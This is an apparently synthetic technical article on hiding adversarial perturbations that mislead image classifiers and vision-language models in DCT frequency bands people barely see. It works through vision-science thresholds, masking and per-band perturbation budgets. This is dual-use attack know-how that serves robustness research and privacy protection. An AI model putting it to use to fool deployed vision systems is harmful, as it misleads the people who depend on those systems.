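# Hiding adversarial perturbations in image frequencies that people barely see

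## Image frequencies, small perturbations and what masking means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misread it, while a person still recognizes what it shows. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a vision-language model (a network that describes pictures in text) reports an ambulance when given a slightly altered photograph of a military tank. Perturbations are useful to attackers, but also to people who want to keep machines away from their pictures. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) lists harder CAPTCHAs, facial privacy and protection against unauthorized AI training as uses.

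All of these users want the change to be hard to see. One way to do this is to put the change into patterns, most of them very fine, that people barely see but the network still responds to. Researchers often call the result "imperceptible" or "nearly invisible". Some have tested this on people, some have computed it from a model of human vision, and some have assumed it.

### The uniform pixel budget

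Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition of an adversarial example as three conditions. Let $F$ be the network's classification, $x$ the original image with correct label $c_x$, and $\hat{x}$ the changed image. Then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if $F(x) = c_x$, $F(\hat{x}) \neq c_x$ and $D(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$. Only the last condition requires the change to be small, so what counts as small depends on the choice of the distance $D$.

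The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the $L_\infty$ distance in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). An image file typically stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, whether the pixel is in a clear sky or a hedge. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) still uses 8/255 for the standard attacks in one of its comparisons.

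The standard way to find a perturbation within the limit is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the network's error would change with each pixel value, moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Many of the pixel changes end up at or near the limit.

Two patterns show what this budget leaves out. Each adds one of the rows below to all eight rows of a plain mid-grey block of 8 by 8 pixels.

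| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth pattern | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.3 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +8.0 |
| Fine pattern | +1.6 | −4.5 | +6.8 | −8.0 | +8.0 | −6.8 | +4.5 | −1.6 |

The smooth pattern has one broad dark stripe with light on either side, and the fine pattern has narrow stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel. Both have a maximum change of 8, so they are equal under the budget. Their Euclidean distances over the block are also similar, at 49 grey levels for the smooth pattern and 46 for the fine one.

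A person at a desk sees the smooth stripes far more easily than the fine ones. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) limit their perturbations with a visibility model that gives the fine pattern a detection threshold three times as high as the smooth one's. On plain grey, the model puts the smooth pattern in the table at about 12 times its threshold and the fine one at nearly 4 times. These figures are calculated and weren't tested on viewers, but they suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 can be visible.

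Attack experiments suggest the same, but the evidence is fairly weak. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared perturbations under a budget of 16/255. Perturbations restricted to smooth patterns were plainly visible in their printed examples, while they called the unrestricted ones imperceptible. They judged this by eye and ran no observer test. However, a team whose method appears in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) warned that unrestricted perturbations of that size may spoil the look of an image.

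Sharif and colleagues tested how well people could recognise the objects in adversarial images. They made two sets from the same 100 thumbnails (32 by 32 pixels), both with a maximum change of one tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 grey levels. They computed one set to score high on similarity to the originals as well, and the other to score low. Participants named the object correctly in 91% of the unaltered images, 79% of the first set and 36% of the second. The maximum change was large, and naming an object is a much coarser task than noticing that something is wrong with a picture. The study also did not vary frequency as such. Still, recognition differed by 43 percentage points between two sets with the same maximum change, so the maximum change cannot be a measure of what people see.

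An image can also look almost the same as the original after a large numerical change. Sharif and colleagues point to slightly rotated or shifted images in which at least one value has changed by 87% of the full range.

### Spatial frequency, the DCT and wavelets

The two patterns in the table differ in spatial frequency, which is how often brightness rises and falls across the image. In an image file, it is measured in cycles per pixel. The smooth pattern completes one cycle every eight pixels, or 0.125 cycles per pixel, and the fine one has a frequency of about 0.44. The highest possible frequency along a row or column is 0.5, because a cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel.

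The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image in these terms. Its most common form, which JPEG compression also uses, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns. Each pattern has a label of two numbers from 0 to 7, which are its half-cycles down and across the block. Pattern (0, 0) is flat and carries the average brightness, while (7, 7) is close to a checkerboard. The smooth pattern in the table is pattern (0, 2) with a weight of 49 and all 63 other weights at zero. The fine pattern is (0, 7) with a weight of 46. Adding up the weighted patterns returns the original 64 pixel values exactly.

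Instead of setting a limit for each pixel, the attacker can set a limit for each of the 64 weights, apply these limits in every block (784 of them in an image of 224 by 224 pixels), and forbid some weights from changing at all. The weights at the same position in every block make up a frequency band. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) takes its limits from a model of the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that observers detect at a stated success rate, and drops the pixel limit.

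Sharma and colleagues applied the DCT to the whole 299 by 299 pixel image and in one setting kept only the 128 by 128 lowest-frequency weights, about 18% of the total. The principle is the same as for an 8 by 8 block, but the position numbers don't correspond to the same frequencies, so anyone comparing results has to convert them to cycles per pixel.

A cosine pattern fills its whole block or image, so you cannot tell from its weight where inside it the detail lies. A wavelet transform also records location. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and their difference, first along the rows and then along the columns. The averages form a coarse image of half the width and height, the differences form three images of fine detail, and the procedure can be repeated on the coarse image. For the two patterns above, one round puts about 85% of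 the smooth pattern's energy (the sum of its squared values) into the averages, but only 4% of the fine pattern's.

*Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) applied this split to perturbations of face photographs at 8/255. Adding a frequency constraint reduced the low-frequency share of the perturbation from 60% to 49%, which left about half of it where people see well. In practice, perturbations described as "high-frequency" are often shifted only this far towards fine detail.

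### From cycles per pixel to cycles per degree

The eye has no access to pixels. What counts for sight is how many cycles fall within one degree of visual angle, and that depends on the screen and on the distance of the viewer. The conversion is one multiplication:

cycles per degree = cycles per pixel × pixels per degree

Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre, which gives 33 pixels per degree of visual angle. At that distance, the smooth pattern has a frequency of 4.1 cycles per degree, inside the range of roughly 2 to 5 where people see contrast best. The fine pattern has a frequency of 14.4 cycles per degree, where people see contrast much less well.

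If the viewer enlarges the picture fourfold, the fine pattern drops to 3.6 cycles per degree, which is in the range people see best. The file is unchanged, so any perturbation distance the attacker computed from it stays the same. A claim that a frequency band is hard to see therefore means little unless it specifies the viewing distance and pixel size.

At 33 pixels per degree, the finest stripes that a file can hold along a row reach 16.5 cycles per degree, and the finest diagonal pattern reaches about 23. The limit of human sight is around 60, so people can see every frequency band in the file on that screen if the contrast is high enough, though the fine bands need more contrast. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, is therefore too loose when it repeats the explanation that high-frequency components are invisible to the human eye. The term "low-frequency" can also mislead, because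 it doesn't always mean "very slow". The lowest 128 rows and columns that Sharma and colleagues kept would reach 7 cycles per degree on the same screen, which includes all the frequencies people see best.

### Insensitivity and masking

Two different effects can keep a perturbation from being seen, and papers often run them together.

Insensitivity depends on the eye and the frequency band. People need more contrast to detect a pattern at 14 cycles per degree than at 4, even on a blank grey card. An attacker who relies on insensitivity can therefore use one table of limits for every image.

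Masking depends on the image. Texture in a picture makes it harder to see an added pattern of similar frequency and orientation in the same place. Suppose an attacker adds the fine stripes to a photograph of a gravel path under a clear sky. In the sky only insensitivity protects them. On the gravel, the picture's own fine detail raises the threshold further. Masking can even hide a pattern in a band where sight is sharp, provided that the image has strong content of that kind right there. The price is that the attacker has to compute the limits afresh for each image and each region. (Brightness has a separate effect, luminance masking: a brighter local background also raises the threshold.)

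Deng and Karam's paper shows how easily insensitivity and masking can be confused. Its introduction explains that visibility thresholds vary with the brightness and frequency content of each image region, and its abstract describes perturbations adapted to "the local frequency content". But the formula depends only on the frequency band, the screen and one fixed mid-grey background, so it gives the same 64 limits for every block of every image. It therefore accounts for insensitivity but not masking. The method could hardly include masking, because it computes a single perturbation for all images, and a fixed pattern can't be adjusted to be stronger over the gravel in one photograph and weaker over the sky in the next.

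### What makes a band useful

A frequency band is useful to an attacker only if people barely see changes in it and the network reacts to them. Evidence for one condition is not evidence for the other, so each has to be tested separately.

Claims about what people can see need evidence from human observers or from a model fitted to data from them. Attack papers often rely on intuition instead. The team in the ImageNet competition starts from the "intuitive fact" that human eyes are insensitive to high frequencies. *DASH* (2025) describes two earlier methods, one that uses wavelets to penalize low-frequency changes and another that drops high-frequency DCT components "that humans cannot perceive". People are less sensitive to fine patterns at normal viewing distances, but intuition is not enough to determine how much a given band can change before they notice.

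Researchers study how networks respond to image frequencies by disturbing one band and observing the output. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) adds random noise in the block DCT, at a strength that uses up the pixel budget, and records how much the network's error grows. Some earlier work instead removed a band, which tests whether the network needs the information there rather than whether added noise there misleads it. The results do not yet give a consistent account. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the relationship between adversarial perturbations and frequency uncertain, and its own analysis locates the important changes in the finer parts of the low bands, contrary to the simple account that places them in high frequencies.

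The smooth perturbations of Sharma and colleagues worked very well against networks with defences, but people could see them, so they meet only half of the condition. Like them, many frequency attacks choose their bands by the network's sensitivity alone. Kouni and colleagues describe a common method in which the attacker selects the range to which models are sensitive, to make the attack stronger or to help it carry over to other networks. Because choosing bands by the network's sensitivity alone ignores what people can see, an attack that works in the frequency domain is not necessarily hidden.

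### Terms for attacks and for image similarity

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one network and also succeeds against another. *Beyond Random Starts* describes attacks that use several stand-in networks at once because the attacker often does not know which model will process the image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, including those whose label changes from wrong to right.

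Papers usually support a claim of invisibility with a similarity score. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels, a logarithmic scale, with higher values for smaller errors. The smooth and fine patterns from the table score almost the same, at 32.4 and 32.9. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), described in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw et al., 2020), feeds both images through a neural network and measures how far its internal activations differ, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike. Experiments are needed to determine how well these scores agree with what observers notice. In their standard forms, none of the three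 accounts for viewing distance.

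## Laboratory measurements of which patterns people cannot see

### How researchers measure a visibility threshold

If you ask people whether they can see a very faint pattern, the answer depends partly on how cautious they are. Vision researchers avoid this problem with a forced choice. Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994), in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, used one to measure how well people see single DCT patterns of 8 by 8 pixels. Each trial had two intervals of plain grey screen. The pattern appeared in one of them, and the observer had to say which, guessing if necessary. A computer chose the contrast for the next trial based on the answers so far. After 64 trials, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the observer was right 82% of the time.

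Luminance is the intensity of the light from the screen, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Contrast here means the difference between the pattern's highest luminance and the average luminance, divided by the average. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so an observer with a threshold of 2% has a sensitivity of 50.

Other laboratories use different procedures. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) showed a small patch of stripes in one of the four quarters of the screen and gave observers unlimited time to respond. In *Contrast masking in human vision*, Legge and Foley (1980) asked observers which of two intervals contained the pattern. They lowered the contrast after three correct answers and raised it after one error, a procedure that settles at the contrast where observers are correct about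 79% of the time.

Observers still see a pattern at its threshold in many trials. When they choose between two intervals, guessing alone gives 50% correct answers. If they either see the pattern or guess, a threshold of 82% correct means that they see it in about 64% of trials. An attacker who wants a pattern to go unseen therefore has to stay some way below the threshold.

### The curve for brightness

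Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, describe the curve of sensitivity against frequency as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. For steady patterns of light and dark, the curve is hump-shaped. Wuerger and colleagues tested 21 observers and found the highest sensitivity at 1 to 2 cycles per degree on all but the dimmest backgrounds. Watson and colleagues' fit to their DCT thresholds peaks at 3.7 cycles per degree. At least part of the difference comes from the size of the patterns. Wuerger and colleagues shrank the patch as the stripes got finer to keep the number of stripes constant, and smaller patches are harder to see.

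Watson and colleagues describe the hump as a parabola on logarithmic axes:

$$\log_{10} S(f) = \log_{10} s_0 - k_0\,(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_0)^2$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity at frequency $f$, $s_0$ is the peak sensitivity, $f_0$ is the peak frequency (3.7 cycles per degree), and $k_0$ (1.73) sets how steeply the curve falls. Sensitivity drops to 70% of its peak at 7.4 cycles per degree and to 24% at 14.7. The fit typically differs from the measured thresholds by 2.9 decibels, a factor of 1.4.

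In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest stripes that people can detect by moving a screen on rails towards or away from 18 observers. They kept the stripes close to maximum contrast. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some individuals reached 60 cycles per degree. The same study gives 65 pixels per degree for a recent 13-inch iPad Pro held 35 cm away. If each image pixel fills one screen pixel, the finest stripes along a row have about 32 cycles per degree, which most people can still see at full contrast.

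Sensitivity also falls towards very low frequencies. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, attribute this to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system damp each other's responses and so weaken the response to gradual changes over a wide area. In principle, an attacker could hide a perturbation at these frequencies too, but only with a transform of an area larger than 8 by 8 pixels. On the desktop screen with 33 pixels per degree, the coarsest striped pattern in an 8 by 8 block has about 2 cycles per degree, close to the peak of sensitivity.

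### Luminance, size and distance from the centre of gaze

Any one experiment varies only two or three conditions, because each threshold takes dozens of trials. The castleCSF model combines 18 data sets by converting their measurements to common units and fitting a single set of parameters, with one multiplier per data set to account for differences in method. The remaining error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, which is similar to the normal variation between observers. The multipliers leave the curve's absolute height less certain than its shape, and an attacker needs the height to set a limit in grey levels.

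In dim light, sensitivity to a pattern grows with the square root of the luminance, and in brighter light it levels off. Fine patterns need more light than coarse ones before this happens, so turning up a dim screen reveals fine perturbations more than coarse ones. Wuerger and colleagues tested backgrounds from 0.02 to 7,000 cd/m² and found that sensitivity to brightness patterns rose with luminance up to 200 cd/m² and then declined. At the dimmest level, sensitivity no longer peaked at medium stripe widths, and people saw the coarsest stripes best.

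Larger patterns are easier to see, up to a critical area that shrinks as the frequency rises. Legge and Foley's three observers had contrast thresholds of about 0.3% for stripes of 2 cycles per degree when the pattern was 6 degrees wide, and 0.5% when it was 0.75 degrees wide. On a typical screen, a change of one grey level out of 255 changes the luminance of a mid-grey by about 1.7%, if luminance rises with the 2.2 power of the stored value. Broad stripes could therefore be visible on a large plain area even at the smallest amplitude that an ordinary image file can hold.

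Sensitivity drops away from the centre of gaze, and for brightness patterns it drops faster at high frequencies. Kwak, Lu and Carrasco (2024), in *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, found that sensitivity also depends on direction. At 6 degrees from the centre, people see contrast better to the left and right than above or below, and better below than above. They also found that people who were more sensitive than others at one of these places tended to be more sensitive at the rest.

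An attacker can't take much advantage of weak peripheral vision, because viewers move their eyes. Variation between people is a more practical problem. castleCSF lists a standard deviation between observers of 2.8 decibels for the data of Wuerger and colleagues. A viewer whose sensitivity is two standard deviations above average would detect patterns at roughly half the average threshold. If an attacker sets the perturbation limit at the average threshold, about half of viewers will have thresholds below it.

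### Colour differences

Researchers measure colour sensitivity with stripes that change in colour while their luminance stays constant, usually between red and green or between yellow and violet. Neither sensitivity curve has the hump at middle frequencies that the luminance curve has. In the main experiment of Wuerger and colleagues, sensitivity was highest for the coarsest stripes, at 0.5 cycles per degree, and fell as the stripes got finer at every light level. Lateral inhibition is much weaker for colour than for luminance, so people see a gradual change in tint across an image relatively well.

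Fine colour detail is harder to see than fine brightness detail because the visual system works out colour by comparing cones, the receptors for daylight vision, that respond to different wavelengths. Each comparison combines signals from several cones, which loses detail, and the cones for short wavelengths are few and far apart. The castleCSF paper cites Mullen's 1985 estimate that the limit for seeing patterns that vary only between red and green is near 12 cycles per degree, about a quarter of the average limit for brightness.

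The 2025 experiment with the sliding screen seems to contradict this. It gave a red-green limit of 89 pixels per degree (about 45 cycles per degree), almost the same as for brightness, and a yellow-violet limit of 53 pixels per degree (about 27 cycles per degree). These limits are probably so high because Ashraf and colleagues showed everyone the same colours. Red and green stripes that have equal luminance for an average eye differ slightly in luminance for most real eyes, and people can detect that difference even when they can't resolve the colours. The castleCSF paper explains similar results in older data this way.

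The higher limit matters for an attacker, because nobody can tune a published image to each viewer's eyes. Fine red-green patterns are therefore less safe for hiding perturbations than Mullen's figure suggests, while fine yellow-violet patterns look safer. Colour has a further advantage over brightness outside the centre of gaze. Between the centre and 10 degrees out, the limit fell by a factor of 2.3 for brightness and nearly 5 for both colour directions.

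The heights of the three curves are not directly comparable, because the scale of contrast for each colour direction is arbitrary. But castleCSF does provide a rule for patterns that mix them. It multiplies the contrast in each direction by the sensitivity for that direction and predicts detection when the squares add up to 1:

$$(S_{A}C_{A})^2 + (S_{RG}C_{RG})^2 + (S_{YV}C_{YV})^2 = 1$$

The subscripts stand for brightness, red-green and yellow-violet. If a perturbation reaches 60% of the threshold in each direction, the sum is 1.08, so people should see it even though none of its three parts is visible alone. This matters for attacks that change the red, green and blue values independently, because they usually disturb all three directions.

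### Thresholds for single DCT patterns

Most of the experiments above used smooth patches of stripes. The patterns in an 8 by 8 block are small and have hard edges, and most vary both across and down. In the early 1990s, Peterson and colleagues measured the visibility thresholds of these patterns directly, at one viewing distance and several luminances, for use in image compression. JPEG rounds the weight of each pattern to save space, and the thresholds indicate how coarsely it can round before people notice. Ahumada and Peterson then built a model to extend the measurements to other distances and luminances.

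Watson and colleagues tested that model at three viewing distances, with 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree. They measured thresholds for 30 of the 64 patterns on a background of 40 cd/m². Five people took part, but the middle distance was the only one with data from all five. The fit at the farthest distance is based on one complete set of thresholds.

The model fit the measurements at all three viewing distances only after the researchers set a separate peak sensitivity for each distance. The peak was 56 at the middle distance and 30 at the farthest, which agrees with the effect of size, since each block covers a quarter of the visual area it covers at the middle distance. At the nearest distance the peak was 51, even though the blocks appeared largest there, and the researchers had no firm explanation. Diagonal patterns were harder to see than horizontal or vertical ones of the same frequency.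 In the fitted model, sensitivity drops to about half at 45 degrees.

A further experiment used 32 pixels per degree and had Solomon as its only observer. The table shows his thresholds on plain grey, as estimated by the best-fitting model.

| Half-cycles along one side of the block | Cycles per degree | Threshold contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | – | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 14 | 7.9% |

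The finest of these patterns needs about three times as much contrast to be visible as the two coarser striped ones. This measurement gives some support to the similar ratio in Deng and Karam's visibility model. Moving a perturbation from coarse to fine patterns gives an attacker a modest gain.

### How image content raises thresholds

To measure masking, Legge and Foley showed a striped mask for a fifth of a second in both intervals of a trial. One interval also contained a second set of stripes, the signal, in the same place. The signal always had a frequency of 2 cycles per degree. The masks ranged in frequency from 1 to 4 cycles per degree and in contrast from 0.05% to 51.2%.

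For masks above about 3%, the signal's threshold rose as a power of the mask's contrast:

$$C_t = (k\,C)^{0.62}$$

Here $C_t$ is the threshold and $C$ the contrast of the mask, both as fractions, and $k$ depends on the mask's frequency. Doubling the mask's contrast raises the threshold by about 54%. When mask and signal have the same frequency, $k$ is 0.0152. A mask with 12.8% contrast gives a threshold of about 2.1%, and one with 51.2% contrast gives 4.9%, about 17 times the threshold without a mask. The strongest mask raises the threshold less when its frequency differs from the signal's, to 2.5% at 4 cycles per degree and 1.6% at 1 cycle per degree.

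Very faint masks, however, lowered the threshold. With a mask of 0.4% contrast at the signal's own frequency, it was about two and a half times lower than with no mask. Legge (1979), in *Spatial frequency masking in human vision*, had also found that at four frequencies from 0.25 to 16 cycles per degree, thresholds did not simply rise with mask contrast.

Legge and Foley explain both the dip and the rise with a single response curve:

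$$F(r) = \frac{45\,|r|^{2.4}}{|r|^2 + 0.0075^2}$$

The input $r$ is the contrast after a filter that favours frequencies near the signal's. An observer notices the signal when it raises the response $F$ clearly above random noise. For small inputs, the response grows as $r^{2.4}$, so it gets steeper as contrast increases. A faint mask raises the input to where the response is steeper, so the same signal changes the response more. For large inputs, the response grows only as $r^{0.4}$, and the signal has to be stronger to have the same effect.

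The dip probably does not matter for photographs. It appears when the mask and the signal are the same regular pattern, but texture in a photograph varies irregularly from block to block. Watson and colleagues therefore expected no dip in photographs and left it out of their masking model.

Their own experiment showed that masking also works between DCT patterns, but the gain was smaller for Solomon. When the mask and signal were the same pattern and the mask was at half the display's range, the fitted thresholds rose by a factor of 3.3 for the pattern with three half-cycles and 2.1 for the one with seven. Masking also spread widely between frequencies. Letting each pattern in the model mask its neighbours, rather than only itself, reduced the unexplained variation by 46%. An attacker who considers only the photograph's strength in the perturbation's frequency band therefore misses part of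 the masking that the image provides.

### From single patterns to a whole perturbation

An adversarial perturbation contains many of these patterns at once, in hundreds of blocks, on top of a photograph. Ashraf and colleagues note in the castleCSF paper that contrast sensitivity covers only a limited class of artificial patterns. Models for photographs can use contrast sensitivity as a component, but they need further assumptions about how patterns combine.

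The number of blocks alone could make a pattern much easier to see. Watson and colleagues report that each block gives the viewer a roughly separate chance of noticing an error, and in their example sensitivity grows with the fourth root of the number of blocks. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 784 blocks, which would raise sensitivity by a factor of 5.3. If the finest pattern in the table filled every block of a plain grey image, its threshold would drop from 7.9% to about 1.5%, which is less than one grey level. This is an extrapolation, and the real drop is probably smaller because people see fine patterns less well away from the centre of gaze. Still, an attacker who applies single-block thresholds to a whole image may produce a visible perturbation.

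Texture has the opposite effect, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger in a given photograph. Legge and Foley used one regular mask at a time, whereas a gravel path contains many frequencies and orientations. The experiments also didn't test the patterns in real images, viewed on the various screens and at the changing distances people normally use.

The observers also differed from ordinary viewers. Legge and Foley's three observers, one of whom was Foley, were practised and heard a tone after each correct answer. They knew where and when to look and what kind of pattern to expect. Someone scrolling past a photograph may well miss a pattern far above these thresholds, but switching back and forth between the original and the altered image is much closer to the laboratory task.

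## From measured thresholds to a perturbation budget for each band

A laboratory threshold is a contrast measured for one pattern on one screen at one viewing distance. An attacker needs a limit for each of the 64 DCT weights, in the units of the image file, that applies to viewers nobody has tested. Deng and Karam took their limits from an image compression formula that converts these thresholds into such limits. Ahumada and Peterson devised the formula in 1992, in *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression*, to predict when people notice the errors that JPEG makes by rounding the weights.

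Rounding a DCT weight to the nearest multiple of a step leaves an error of at most half the step, so if the step is twice the visibility threshold, no single error exceeds the threshold. An attacker can use the same threshold to limit how far to move the weight, because rounding and the attack both add a DCT pattern to one block at some amplitude.

### The formula step by step

Take the pattern $(k_1, k_2)$, with $k_1$ half-cycles down the block and $k_2$ across it. Its frequency at the eye, in cycles per degree, is

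$$f(k_1,k_2) = \frac{\sqrt{k_1^2 + k_2^2}}{2Nw}$$

where $N = 8$ is the width of the block in pixels and $w$ is the width of one pixel in degrees of visual angle. For a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre, Deng and Karam use $w = 0.0303$. Each extra half-cycle along one side then adds about 2.06 cycles per degree.

A pattern that varies both down and across is the sum of two sets of slanted stripes that lean in opposite directions, each with half the amplitude. The angle between them is

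$$\theta = \arcsin\frac{2\,f(k_1,0)\,f(0,k_2)}{f(k_1,k_2)^2}$$

which is 0 for plain horizontal or vertical stripes and 90 degrees when $k_1 = k_2$. The eye combines the two sets only partly, so patterns of this kind need more contrast. The threshold itself is

$$\log_{10} T = \log_{10}\frac{T_{min}}{r + (1-r)\cos^2\theta} + K\,(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_{min})^2$$

Here $T$ is the luminance difference between the brightest and darkest points of a pattern that people can just see. The lowest threshold is $T_{min}$, at the frequency $f_{min}$, and $K$ sets how fast the threshold rises on either side. The formula is the parabola that Watson and colleagues fitted to sensitivity, turned upside down. The constant $r$ is 0.7, which raises the threshold by 43% when $\theta$ is 90 degrees.

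The other three values depend on the background luminance $L$:

$$T_{min} = \frac{L}{S_0}, \qquad f_{min} = f_0\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.182}, \qquad K = K_0\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.0706}$$

with $S_0 = 94.7$, $f_0 = 6.78$ cycles per degree and $K_0 = 3.125$. These expressions hold from 13.45 to 300 cd/m². On darker backgrounds $T_{min}$ changes more slowly, with the 0.649 power of $L$, and above 300 cd/m² $f_{min}$ and $K$ stay constant. Deng and Karam assume a screen that ranges from 0 to 175 cd/m², so mid-grey has a luminance of 87.8. That gives $T_{min} = 0.93$ cd/m², $f_{min} = 5.4$ cycles per degree and $K = 2.87$.

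The last step turns luminance into a DCT weight:

$$t = \frac{M\,T}{2\,c_1 c_2\,(L_{max} - L_{min})}$$

$M$ is 255, the number of steps between black and white, and $L_{max} - L_{min}$ is the luminance range of the screen. Together they convert $T$ into grey levels. The 2 is there because $T$ is measured from peak to trough, which is twice the pattern's amplitude. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from the DCT and convert the amplitude into a weight. Each is 0.354 if its half-cycle number is zero and 0.5 otherwise.

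### Two positions worked out

The finest pattern, (7,7), has a frequency of 20.4 cycles per degree. Its angle $\theta$ is 90 degrees, so the first part of the formula gives 0.93/0.7, or 1.33 cd/m². The distance from the best frequency multiplies this by 8.9, which makes $T$ about 11.8 cd/m². The threshold for the weight is then

$$t(7,7) = \frac{255 \times 11.8}{2 \times 0.25 \times 175} \approx 34$$

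which corresponds to an amplitude of about 8.6 grey levels.

Pattern (0,3) has upright stripes at 6.2 cycles per degree, close to the best frequency, so $T$ is only 0.95 cd/m²:

$$t(0,3) = \frac{255 \times 0.95}{2 \times 0.177 \times 175} \approx 3.9$$

The (0,3) pattern reaches its visibility threshold at an amplitude of about 0.7 grey levels. An attacker who trusts the formula can therefore make the finest pattern, (7,7), about 12 times as strong before it becomes visible. By the same calculation, the uniform pixel budget of 8 grey levels is just under the threshold for (7,7) and far above the threshold for (0,3).

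The table below lists the thresholds for all 64 weights under these conditions. The row gives the number of half-cycles down the block, and the column gives the number across.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 17.3 | 12.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| **1** | 12.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| **2** | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
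| **3** | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| **4** | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 16.6 |
| **5** | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
| **6** | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 21.3 | 27.1 |
| **7** | 12.6 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 27.1 | 34.4 |

Comparing amplitudes requires multiplying each table entry by 0.125 in the top left corner, 0.177 in the rest of the top row and left column, and 0.25 everywhere else. The flat pattern in the corner has zero frequency, so the formula can't produce a value for it, and Deng and Karam use the $T$ of the coarsest stripes instead.

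In the most visible bands, the limits are too small for the image file to store exactly. On a plain grey background, pattern (0,3) at its threshold changes each pixel by less than one level. When the software rounds the pixel values to whole numbers to save the image, the changes become +1, 0 or −1, and the pattern's weight rises from 3.9 to about 5.1, which is 30% above the threshold.

### How much the numbers depend on the version of the model

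In December 1993, Ahumada, Watson and Peterson published a revised set of constants based on more measurements. The revised curve is less steep, with $K_0 = 2$ instead of 3.125, and $r$ is 0.6. That value of $r$ comes from adding the fourth powers of the strengths of the two sets of slanted stripes, so two sets at half strength are together as visible as one set at 0.59 of full strength. The revision also has a factor $s$ for the number of blocks that contain the pattern. This factor is 1 for a single block and falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of blocks, so for 16 by 16 blocks the threshold is a quarter of its single-block value.

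Deng and Karam use the older constants, which have no such factor. The table compares the threshold amplitudes in grey levels, calculated for the same screen and distance.

| Version of the model | Pattern (0,3) | Pattern (7,7) |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and Karam's constants | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| The same constants, with an ordinary screen curve | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 1993 revision, one block | 3.2 | 21.5 |
| 1993 revision, 784 blocks | 0.6 | 4.1 |

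The older formula's thresholds are far too low for a single block, although that is what it appears to describe. For (0,3), its limit is nearly five times stricter than the revised limit for a single block and close to the revised limit for a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels. The early measurements may explain this. According to Solomon, Watson and Ahumada (1994), in *Visibility of DCT basis functions*, the first experiments on DCT thresholds showed images in which the pattern was repeated. But for (7,7), the band an attacker most wants to use, the older formula allows about twice as much as the revised one for a whole image. The gap is wider for the coarsest stripes, (0,1), where the older formula allows 2.2 grey levels and the revised one about 0.6.

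The second row of the table concerns the screen. The formula treats luminance as proportional to the stored pixel value, but on an ordinary screen, one grey level near mid-grey changes the luminance about twice as much as this implies, so the thresholds in grey levels drop by about a third for (7,7) and by half for (0,3). Screen brightness matters less. Under the older formula, doubling it would lower the threshold for (7,7) from 34 to about 25 and leave the one for (0,3) almost unchanged.

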